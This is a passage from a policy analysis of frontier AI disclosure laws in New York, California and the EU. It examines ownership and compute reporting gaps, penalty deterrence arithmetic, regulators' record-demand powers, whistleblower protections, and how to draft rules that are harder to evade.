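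The older labor law requires the names of anyone who owns half of either the registering company or its ultimate parent, but Section 1428 mentions only interests in the developer. Someone who owns 60 percent of the listed parent should therefore be named only if "beneficially own" includes ownership through another company.

A US stock-market listing replaces much of this lost information, since holders of more than 5 percent of the voting shares have to report to the SEC. But New York's act doesn't specify where a parent's shares must trade or how many must be listed. A parent with a small listing on a foreign exchange could rely on the 50 percent rule even if the exchange required little disclosure.

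A move under a listed parent is also easier to detect after the developer's first filing, because the change of ownership should require a new statement, which DIGIT can compare with the old one. If the developer reorganizes before it first registers, DIGIT has no earlier statement to compare.

### A new company with the same owners

The five-year list of former owners may help DIGIT recognize a successor company, but the older labor law requires more identifying information. It requires a taxpayer number and every name used in the past five years, including predecessors' names. Section 1428 requires only the names under which the developer does business now.

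The older law also lets the state penalize owners. According to FindLaw's *Minimum net worth, bonding and reporting*, two violations within five years can bar anyone who "was or should have been" on the owners' list from a new registration for two years. Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 924* shows that the state can also fine holders of 5 percent or more. Section 1428 contains neither rule, so even if DIGIT discovered that the owners of a penalized developer had started another one, it would have no power under that section to refuse the new developer's registration.

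The new company may not have to register. If it buys the old company's model and does no large-scale training of its own, it can argue that it hasn't used enough computing power itself to be a frontier developer. DIGIT would then have to learn of the transfer from the old company's filing or a sale contract.

### What truthful filings by three developers would contain

A truthful list of owners may reveal little about who controls a developer, as the examples of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta show. The table assumes that all three count as large frontier developers on 1 January 2027.

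| Developer | Likely names on a truthful list | What the list would omit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (listed) | Probably none | Large minority shareholders and the trust's power to elect directors |
| OpenAI (private) | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank and any others with at least 5 percent | The size of each stake and the Foundation's power to appoint directors |
| Meta (listed) | None if "interest" means shares, or Mark Zuckerberg if it means votes | The difference between his shares and his votes |

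When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its threshold for disclosing owners rose from 5 percent to 50 percent. Amazon's and Google's capped stakes are far below 50 percent, so Anthropic does not have to name either company. In 2023 Anthropic described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose special shares would let it elect a majority of the board. If the trust still has that power, it can choose most of the directors without owning half the company. DIGIT will learn more about Anthropic's ownership from its stock-market filings than from its disclosure statement.

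OpenAI's list should be more informative because the company is still private. When it reorganized in October 2025, it reported that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reported a stake of about 11 percent that December. New investment has since changed these percentages. The Foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI's directors, but the list would show it as just one of several shareholders. SoftBank invests through its Vision Fund 2, so OpenAI might name the fund, the group or both.

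Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of Meta's votes in 2025 with less than 15 percent of its shares, because his shares carry extra votes. Meta could truthfully report that nobody owned half its shares, but DIGIT could reply that more than half the votes is a majority "interest". Meta already publishes his voting power in its annual filings, so the dispute would matter more for a company listed in a country with weaker disclosure rules.

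### What ownership registers have recorded

Since 2016, British companies have had to identify the people who control them, generally including anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes. For years Companies House, the national register, accepted these entries without checking them. Global Witness, a campaign group, found in *The Companies We Keep* (2018) that about 4,000 owners were listed as under two years old. More than 335,000 companies, roughly one in twelve, said they had no controlling owner. Some of those claims may be true, since a company with five equal shareholders has nobody above 25 percent.

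Companies House gained powers to question and reject suspicious information in March 2024. It began compulsory identity checks on 18 November 2025, with a year's transition for existing directors and owners, and expected six to seven million people to need them. The checks should make it harder to register an invented owner. They don't prove that the person registered as the owner actually owns the company, so someone who lends their name to the true owner can still pass.

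Britain's separate register of foreign companies that own land shows the limits of verification more clearly. A regulated professional, such as a lawyer or accountant, must verify a company's information before it registers. Yet *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) found that essential ownership information was missing or not public for 71 percent of the properties studied, about 109,000 of 152,000. Most of the gaps came from how the government designed the register, including its treatment of trusts, rather than from companies breaking the rules, so better identity checks wouldn't have filled them.

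The United States has dropped most of its plan for a federal register of company owners. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), a rule from the Treasury's financial-crimes agency, noted that few American jurisdictions required companies to disclose their beneficial owners. The rule would have created a confidential register covering about 32.6 million companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, and GAO puts the number still covered at about 20,000, or 0.06 percent of the original total. The foreign companies still covered no longer have to report their American owners.

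The exemption makes little direct difference to a large AI developer, because companies with a US office, more than 20 full-time employees and over $5 million in annual receipts were already exempt. It matters more for the small companies that may hold the developer's shares, because a shell company with no staff would have had to report its owners under the original rule. GAO recommended that the Treasury find ways to address the resulting information gap, but the Treasury disagreed.

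New York's own ownership disclosure law for limited liability companies (LLCs) took effect in January 2026. It uses the federal definition of a reporting company, so after the federal exemption it covers only LLCs formed abroad and registered to do business in New York. A Delaware LLC that owns 8 percent of an AI developer doesn't have to report its owners under either law.

### Tracing the owner of a shareholding

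An examiner who finds a Delaware LLC on a developer's list would need to combine several records to identify its owners. Delaware doesn't collect the names of an LLC's members or managers. However, the agent that receives the LLC's legal documents must keep a record of a contact person and take steps to verify the identity of the customer who formed the company. GAO found that only four of the jurisdictions requiring regular company reports collect shareholder information, while 30 states collect the names of LLC members or managers.

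| Record | What it can show | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's share register and investor contracts | Registered shareholders, votes and board rights | The person behind a shareholder, or a private agreement |
| Shareholder's bank records | Who paid for the shares, and usually the shareholder's main owners | Smaller owners, or recent changes |
| Tax records of a fund or an LLC with several members | Each member's share of the profits | A person with control but no share |
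| Investment adviser's SEC filing | Who owns and controls the adviser | Who invested in its funds |
| Nonprofit's annual tax return | Its officers, directors and trustees | The people behind a corporate trustee |
| National-security review of a foreign investment | The foreign investor's owners and its rights in the developer | Investments that nobody had to report |

The investor contracts are the best place to start because the developer already has them. They show who can appoint directors or block decisions, which a list of shareholders doesn't. An examiner should also ask for side letters, since these often give one investor rights that don't appear in the main agreement.

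Bank records can reveal a stake split among several companies. If five companies each paid for 4.9 percent with money from one account, the examiner has good reason to ask whether they share an owner. A shared address is weaker evidence, because thousands of unrelated companies can use the same agent's address. Banks generally identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a corporate customer, along with one person who controls it. Since February 2026, FinCEN has let banks limit this check to when a customer opens its first account, unless new facts cast doubt on the information or the bank's own risk assessment requires another check. The bank's ownership records may therefore be out of date.

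The bank's threshold is also too high to cover everyone New York may want to know about. Someone who owns 20 percent of a company that holds 30 percent of a developer has an indirect 6 percent economic stake in the developer, but the bank doesn't have to identify them as an owner.

Tax records can include smaller stakes. Funds and LLCs with several members usually file as partnerships and give each member a Schedule K-1 form reporting their share of the profits. The application for an employer identification number is less useful because it names just one responsible person, although Internal Revenue Service officials told GAO that it was the only tax form designed to collect beneficial-ownership information. As with the developer's own tax return, DIGIT would normally have to ask the filer for a copy.

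The most detailed record of foreign investors may come from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a federal body that reviews foreign investments for national-security risks. It can examine a minority investment in a sensitive technology business if the investor gains a board seat or access to important technical information. Its files are confidential, but DIGIT could ask the developer whether it notified the committee and request a copy of what it submitted. Many notifications are voluntary, so a developer that never submitted one may still have foreign investors. In the United Kingdom, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. An investor with 24.5 percent would also be below this threshold, so it wouldn't have to notify the government unless it had other rights that amounted to control.

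## Penalties, inspections and whistleblowers

A company that could hide a training run, part of its revenue or an investor still has to decide whether hiding it is worth the risk. The economist Gary Becker analysed this kind of choice in 1968. In its simplest form, his condition is that concealment pays when:

G > p × F

Penalties deter a company from concealing a fact only if its expected loss, which is what it would lose if caught multiplied by the chance that the authorities discover and prove the concealment, exceeds what it gains by concealing the fact. A $10 million fine with a 5 percent chance of discovery therefore deters concealment only when the gain is below $500,000.

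### The cost of filing nothing

Suppose a developer with just over $500 million in revenue has used more than 10^26 operations, and saves $2 million in staff, lawyers and outside assessors by filing nothing in New York for a year. The act lets DIGIT charge $1,000 for each day without a disclosure statement, according to the text on the New York State Senate website. That comes to $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of the developer's annual revenue. If this were the only penalty, the developer would still save more than $1.6 million even if DIGIT were certain to catch it.

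The Attorney General can seek much more, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. The total depends on how a court counts violations. A developer that files and publishes nothing omits at least three documents: the disclosure statement, the safety framework and the transparency report for a new model. It may also omit four quarterly risk summaries. However, the act requires a summary only of "any assessment" of internal use, so a developer that made no assessments could argue that it had nothing to summarise.

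The table assumes that every omission after the first counts as a subsequent violation. The last column gives the chance of discovery at which the expected penalty equals the $2 million saving.

| Maximum sanction | Amount | Share of $500 million revenue | Break-even chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, daily penalty for a year | $365,000 | 0.07 percent | Concealment pays even if discovery is certain |
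| The same, plus one violation | $1.4 million | 0.3 percent | Concealment pays even if discovery is certain |
| The same, with three missing documents | $7.4 million | 1.5 percent | 27 percent |
| The same, with seven missing documents | $19.4 million | 3.9 percent | 10 percent |
| EU, 3 percent of turnover | $15 million | 3 percent | 13 percent |

The developer would dispute New York's higher totals. It could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows a penalty for an earlier one, or that one mistaken belief about its compute caused only one violation. The amounts are also maximums, and a court sets the penalty according to the severity of the violation.

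DIGIT can also collect the developer's unpaid share of the office's costs, but the act adds no surcharge. A developer with a 20 percent chance of being caught can therefore expect to save 80 percent of its share by not registering.

Being barred from operating could cost a developer more than the fines. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. If New York customers provide a tenth of the developer's revenue, each week of suspension would cost it about $1 million. DIGIT's penalties don't include an order to stop, so the state would probably have to ask a court for one. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly or persistently breaks the law.

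In the EU, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the maximum grows with turnover above 500 million euros. A developer with $5 billion in revenue could be fined $150 million. The expected fine would then exceed a $2 million saving if the chance of discovery were above 1.3 percent. New York's maximum for seven missing documents would still be $19.4 million, less than 0.4 percent of that developer's revenue.

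California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can seek them, and only from large frontier developers. The law sets no higher rate for later violations and, because it has no register, no daily penalty for failing to file.

Honest filing is almost certainly cheaper for a famous developer, because its absence from DIGIT's public list would be obvious. A little-known developer is much less likely to be caught. If its chance of being caught is 2 percent, a $19.4 million penalty has an expected cost of only about $390,000.

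The calculation is different for a developer that registers but hides an owner. Suppose an investor offers $1 billion on condition that its name stays off the list of owners. The daily penalty for a false list comes to $365,000 a year, which would be a small expense for either party. The Attorney General might be able to add a penalty of up to $1 million by arguing that an incomplete list is not a "compliant document".

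The start date of the daily penalty is also open to dispute. The penalty applies while a developer "fails to correct false information", which could start on the day of filing or only when the developer learns of the error. If a court ruled that the penalty starts only after DIGIT notifies the developer, a developer could file a false list, wait for DIGIT to notice, then correct it and pay very little.

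### Which false figures are punishable

New York's general ban on misleading statements doesn't cover false compute or revenue figures, and the daily penalty would apply to them only if DIGIT asked for those figures on its form.

Suppose DIGIT writes to an unregistered company to ask why it hasn't filed, and the company replies that its model took 0.9 × 10^26 operations, knowing the figure is 1.2 × 10^26. The state can penalise the missing disclosure statement, but the RAISE Act has no penalty for the false reply. The reply is probably an offence under New York's Penal Law, which makes it a crime to knowingly give a public office a false written statement for its records, and a more serious crime if the purpose is to defraud the state.

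The same law makes it a crime to falsify business records with intent to defraud. This could apply to a coverage memorandum that a company wrote to mislead investigators, even if the company never sent it to anyone. In both cases prosecutors would have to prove what somebody knew or intended, which would be difficult if the company had chosen the lowest of several defensible estimates.

EU law is broader. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" among the grounds for a fine. A company can therefore be fined for giving a false compute figure in reply to a Commission request, and a false figure in a notification would also breach the duty to show that the model meets the threshold. Negligence is enough for a fine, so a company can't escape one just by showing that it believed its figure.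 It would have a good defence if the error was within the Commission's 30 percent margin and the company had documented its assumptions.

### Powers to demand records

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documentation that the Act requires model providers to keep, which includes training compute, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This power covers any company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU, even one that never notified the Commission. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for errors.

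Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That title could mislead a provider because, according to an article on Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system (a product built on a model). Article 91 makes no such exception for requests about the models themselves, and a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

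If the documents aren't sufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules also covered model weights and the model's hosting infrastructure.

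Such an evaluation would provide only some of the information needed to calculate training compute. An examiner can count a model's parameters from its weights, but the architecture formula also requires the number of training tokens, which can't be read from the weights. A model with 100 billion active parameters might have taken 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens, or 1.2 × 10^25 on 20 trillion. The Commission would need the training logs to tell which, so the power to request records is more useful for checking compute than the power to test the model.

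In some cases, the Commission can inspect company premises and interview people, but Mondaq describes these powers only for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. These include systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. An inspection of the chatbot might turn up evidence about the model's training, but the developer could object if the inspection's stated purpose had nothing to do with compute.

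New York's act gives DIGIT no express power to demand compute records or enter a developer's offices. Its rulemaking section lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements, and DIGIT's parent department has general investigative powers that may extend to the act. The Attorney General has a firmer basis for demanding records, because section 63(12) allows her to issue subpoenas before she sues. Section 63(12) also isn't limited to large frontier developers, so she might be able to use it against a smaller one that repeatedly ignores its duties.

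As the National Law Review points out, the act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so the state will depend heavily on the AI enforcement unit that the Attorney General announced on 17 November 2026. A competitor that suspects a false classification can send the state a tip, but it can't sue under the act and use the lawsuit to obtain the developer's records.

The independent auditors that Illinois requires would need to know which models a developer's safety framework covers, and could reasonably ask how much compute each one took. But this does not oblige them to verify the compute figure. A company that wrongly treats itself as exempt from the law would not hire an auditor at all.

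### The first European requests

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. The best-supported date for the requests is 24 August, though only Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives it. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out. The error may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

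Sources also disagree on the number of companies. Mondaq says that more than 30 received requests because they hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. But Borak and Boursorama both attribute to the Commission a total of more than 30 for all the requests. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said in October that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. Her numbers fit the Commission's total, so the training-data group was probably closer to 20 than to 30.

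The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and TVN24 says some were Chinese. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. Mätzler says the AI Office also expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, which would normally require a compute estimate.

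The missing training-data summaries show what can happen when a duty has no penalty behind it. The duty to publish them began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. Of the five summaries it assessed, mostly from open-source developers, four met the required standard. Small teams could evidently do the work, so cost is a poor explanation for why the leading companies published nothing. Some of them may have been relying on the EU AI Act's transition period, which gives models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027.

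A missing compute notification is much harder to find than a missing summary, which anyone can notice by checking the developer's website. The Commission has to learn about the model's training before it knows that a notice was due. The first requests therefore show that the Commission will pursue visible omissions by known companies, but they are weaker evidence that it could find a hidden one.

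The AI Office's staff is small for the task. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more. The compliance team has roughly one person for each of the over 30 companies to be questioned. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

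Discovery doesn't always lead to a fine, which further reduces the expected penalty. The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice". The EU also faces political pressure against large fines. Soares reports that President Trump threatened it with "a very big price" after it announced an 890 million euro fine against Google under a different law. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could do more damage than a fine. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, so a developer with many European customers has more to lose than the 3 percent fine.

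### What employees know

Many employees are likely to know about a large training run. Engineers restart it after hardware failures, other teams wait for chips, and the finance department pays a bill that could exceed $100 million. Engineers also commonly set the size of each adjustment to the weights according to how much of the planned run remains, so several of them need to know its total length. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 names more than 500 contributors, although many worked on only one part of the project.

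If n people know about a concealed run and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 200 people know about a false disclosure and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. It falls to 18 percent if only 20 people know, or if each of the 200 has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting. A developer can therefore lower its risk by telling fewer people or by making each of them less likely to talk. The 87 percent is probably too high because colleagues' decisions aren't independent. They often share the same loyalties, own shares in the same company and fear the same consequences.

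An employee also has to realise that something is wrong. Engineers may know how many tokens a model processed without knowing what the legal department told a regulator. New York's public list helps because an engineer who worked on a run above 10^26 operations can check whether the employer is on it. The EU AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Neither list would expose a developer that registered but kept a second model out of its count.

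Fewer people can expose false disclosures about revenue or ownership than about compute. Revenue depends on contracts and accounting choices that mainly the finance department and auditors see. A secret agreement between investors may be known only to the investors, a founder and their lawyers, who generally have to keep it confidential. Whistleblowers are therefore most likely to help check compute and least likely to help check ownership.

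### Where employees can report

The laws differ in which employees they protect and where those employees can take their evidence.

| | California | EU | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific protection for AI staff | Yes, in SB 53 | Yes, the Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act | None in the RAISE Act |
| People protected | SB 53 protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. The general labor law protects other employees | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Employees, former employees and individual contractors, under the general labor law |
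| Where to report outside the company | Attorney General or a federal authority | AI Office's anonymous tool, or national authorities | Any public body, but with no dedicated channel for an undeclared run |
| Channel inside the company | Anonymous, at large frontier developers | Generally required at companies with 50 or more workers | Not required by the RAISE Act |

California's special whistleblower protection may not cover the people who know the compute figure. SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who runs the cluster or an accountant who pays for it may not. They would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency. A developer that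 wrongly classes itself as small also won't set up an internal reporting channel.

New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law provides much of the missing protection. It bars employers from retaliating against workers who tell a public body about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. Workers normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, which could give a dishonest company time to prepare. One exception covers workers who reasonably believe that the employer would destroy evidence or conceal the activity, as it might if the complaint concerned false compute records.

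The act requires DIGIT to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. But an undeclared training run isn't an incident under the act's definition, which covers events such as a harmful loss of control over a model. DIGIT must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. An employee who wants to report a missing registration can still write to DIGIT or the Attorney General.

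The EU has the most developed whistleblowing channel. Help Net Security describes a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can anonymously send evidence to the AI Office and answer its questions. *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page summarising the AI Office's guidance, says that legal protection against retaliation for reports about the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Before then, whistleblowers relied mainly on confidentiality.

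Two other European channels are less useful for exposing hidden compute. The general complaints tool requires people to identify themselves and does not cover the duties of model providers. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about its provider, but they also have to give their names, and they rarely know how much compute the provider used.

An engineer in San Francisco can report anonymously through the AI Office's tool but may have little legal protection if the employer identifies them. The EU directive works through member states' national laws, which would be difficult to enforce against an American employer. SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a foreign regulator. California's general whistleblower law protects reports about breaches of American law, so it may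 not protect an employee who reports only a breach of the AI Act. If the conduct also breaks California law, the engineer would be safer reporting it to the state's Attorney General.

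## Writing disclosure rules that are harder to evade

Larger fines do little to deter a developer that doesn't expect to be caught. Drafters can often achieve more by changing who has to report and by requiring someone else to report the same facts. Lawmakers still have the chance to write such rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. It notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law, and that Congress is considering its own bills.

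### Who has to file

California and New York require nothing from a developer that has decided it is below their thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, warns that such a rule can fail through "null compliance". Its example is a New York City law that requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a 2024 study and found only 18 audits. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software.

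Requiring a negative declaration would remove much of this ambiguity. A company near the threshold would have to state that it is below the threshold and give the figure it relies on. If the figure were false, the company would have made a false statement to a public office instead of keeping quiet.

The drafter has to choose a lower threshold at which companies must start to declare. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, discusses a "safety buffer", which places some duties below the main threshold because later changes to a finished model can improve it as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. For a main threshold of 10^26 operations, the lower threshold would be between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 would be convenient, because developers that sell in Europe already have to work out whether they exceed it.

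The lower threshold also makes lying harder. A company that has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations can escape New York's law today by understating its compute by 17 percent. To avoid filing anything under the new rule, it would have to claim less than 10^25, a twelfth of the true figure. Outside estimates are too rough to expose a 17 percent understatement, but they could well expose one that large. The state would also have an easier case against a company that filed nothing, since the state would only need to prove that the company had passed 10^25.

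The burden falls on companies that pose little risk. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models that appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and the number has grown since. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover far more, since the Institute for Law & AI counts over 200 models above it. A dishonest company could still sign a false declaration, so the rule helps only if the regulator has other evidence to check the declaration against.

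### What should trigger the duties

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should regulate large developers rather than particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that training compute thresholds already miss some capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 operations.

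Their second argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a developer's security systems. A developer might also combine a powerful model that lacks information about biological weapons with a weaker one that has it. A rule that applies to the whole company can cover all of these dangers. It also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model, because the company can report at regular intervals whatever it has released.

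Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Counting planned spending would avoid the delay in New York's revenue test, which can leave a fast-growing developer exempt from the heavier duties for most of a year.

Research spending is easier to check than compute in one respect, because auditors already examine it. But "advanced AI research" isn't a standard line in a company's accounts. A developer could book research chips as a cost of serving customers, or get cheap computing from an investor. If it buys $2 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years, only $400 million appears in each year's expenses. The $1 billion figure is also high. At $140 million per run, a developer with no other research costs could do seven training runs of 10^26 operations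 for $980 million and stay below it.

The California report instead recommends using compute only as a first filter, alongside other measures, and advises against "generic developer-level thresholds" such as the number of employees. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, while a test based on size might cover a large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. This advice conflicts only partly with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because the measure they propose, spending on AI research, is specific to the industry. The main disagreement is about small companies with strong models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept their test would miss. They also admit that they don't have a very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

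A developer can estimate compute before training starts, a practical advantage that the California report also notes. Compute can therefore trigger duties that apply during training, unlike test results and user numbers.

The table compares New York's test for the heavier duties with Ball and Ramakrishnan's for four invented developers.

| Developer | Compute above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | Research spending above $1 billion |
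|---|---|---|
| Start-up: one model of 1.5 × 10^26, revenue of $40 million, research budget of $1.2 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Subsidiary: one model of 1.1 × 10^26, group revenue of $50 billion, research budget of $400 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Established firm: three models of 0.9 × 10^26, revenue of $3 billion, research budget of $1.5 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Distiller: one model of 5 × 10^24, revenue of $50 million, research budget of $60 million | Not covered | Not covered |

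A developer can escape a law that joins two tests with "and" by getting below either one, but has to get below both if the law joins them with "or". Applying the heavier duties to anyone above 10^26 operations or $1 billion of research spending would cover the first three developers. Revenue works better as an exemption for companies that are small by every measure, because using it as another alternative trigger would cover every large supermarket. The heavier duties would apply to the start-up in the table even though it sells almost nothing, but with a research budget of $1.2 billion it can afford to write a safety framework.

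The distiller escapes both tests, so only a regulator's designation would bring it in. The EU AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's test results, its energy use and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, among other criteria. The main objection to designation is that developers can't predict it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A statute can reduce this problem by listing the criteria, requiring written reasons and granting a right of appeal. The regulator should also commission its own tests because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them would trigger regulation.

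Any number in the statute will go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI recommends letting the regulator change it, a power that New York's legislature kept for itself. The Institute also cites a survey in which federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a fixed interval.

### Defining the figure

A developer that can choose how to calculate its compute can pick the method that gives the lowest result. The simplest remedy is to adopt the European Commission's counting rules and list any exceptions. The filing should give both the architecture-based and hardware-based calculations, the number of tokens, the chip-hours, and the utilisation that the developer expected before the run.

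No set of rules will cover every case. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count work that it repeats after a crash, or the computing used by a model that keeps learning after release. They also ask about a new model whose design came largely from an older, regulated one. They think these questions can be answered, but they doubt that lawmakers can answer them clearly and keep up with the technology. They expect different states to give different answers.

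Drafters can make the rules harder to evade by requiring developers to list doubtful items separately. A developer with 0.8 × 10^26 undisputed operations and 0.3 × 10^26 doubtful ones would report both numbers. It could still argue that it was below the threshold, but the regulator would know about the doubtful operations and could contest the claim. The statute could also presume that operations count in unsettled cases. Some honest developers would then have to comply because they couldn't show that certain experiments contributed nothing.

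Pistillo and Villalobos propose a stronger correction for distilled models, in which regulators would account for a compute saving of up to about ten times. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations might then count as 1.2 × 10^26. That would close the distillation gap, but ten is the top of a range based on weak evidence, and the correction would greatly overstate how much compute many developers had saved. Requiring developers to name the teacher model and state its compute would give the regulator most of the same information without relying on an assumed multiplier.

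Developers should also report their total computing for the year. Suppose a group has 20,000 chips, which provide 175 million chip-hours a year. It might report 60 million for its main training run, 15 million for generating private data, 40 million for other research, 45 million for serving customers and 15 million idle. These figures have to add up to 175 million. If the group leaves the data generation out of the model's total, those hours still have to appear somewhere in the annual account. The same is true of hours spent on a secret teacher model or on a run divided between subsidiaries.

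The yearly total is useful as a check on the other figures, but it can't replace the figure for each model, because a run that lasts from October to March falls into two years. It would also be a poor trigger, because a company that trains hundreds of small weather models could exceed 10^26 operations in a year without producing anything dangerous. Calculating the total requires companies to sort every chip-hour into a category, but those that allocate computing budgets to teams already do much of this work.

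### Anti-avoidance clauses

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer could split its research spending among several companies. They reply that American law can already deal with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company that is only a front and hold its owners responsible, bankruptcy courts can treat related companies as one, and labor and banking law have tests for companies under common control. They add that so few firms are at the frontier that bad-faith evasion would be particularly obvious.

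That is probably right about famous developers but less convincing for little-known ones. Veil piercing also requires a lawsuit and usually proof of abuse. Drafters can avoid the need for it by writing the result into the statute. The statute should add together the compute used by affiliates and by people acting in concert, as New York already does with affiliates' revenue. A company that continues training someone else's model should count the compute used to produce the weights it received, and a company that takes over a frontier model should take over the duties as well.

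A clause in California's vetoed SB 1047 covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. An earlier draft went further and covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have dealt with distillation, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied.

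A general clause could cover arrangements that its drafters did not foresee. Federal law makes it a crime to split bank deposits to avoid a report, even if the money was obtained legally. Federal tax law disregards certain transactions that have no real effect or purpose apart from saving tax. An AI law could similarly disregard any arrangement that leaves a developer with substantially the same model and has no substantial purpose except to stay below a threshold.

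The clause must not apply to genuine avoidance, such as stopping training early and accepting a weaker model. It would also rarely apply to distillation, because the developer can always say it wanted a smaller model that is cheaper to run. It would work best against training that a developer divides among shell companies.

### Reports from a third party

The best evidence for third-party reporting comes from income tax. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

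The abstract of the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, gives an evasion rate of 0.3 percent for income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, also reported, and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income, so the two rates imply overall evasion of about 2 percent. Audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income the next year, but had no significant effect on third-party-reported income, where there was almost nothing left to correct. The paper concludes that most Danes pay their taxes because they can't cheat, not because they are unusually honest.

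The experiment randomized audits and letters, but not which income third parties reported. Wages differ from self-employment income in other ways, so third-party reporting may not explain the whole gap between 0.3 and 37 percent. Auditors also miss some hidden income, so the true rates are probably higher. Still, the gap is so large that third-party reporting probably explains much of it.

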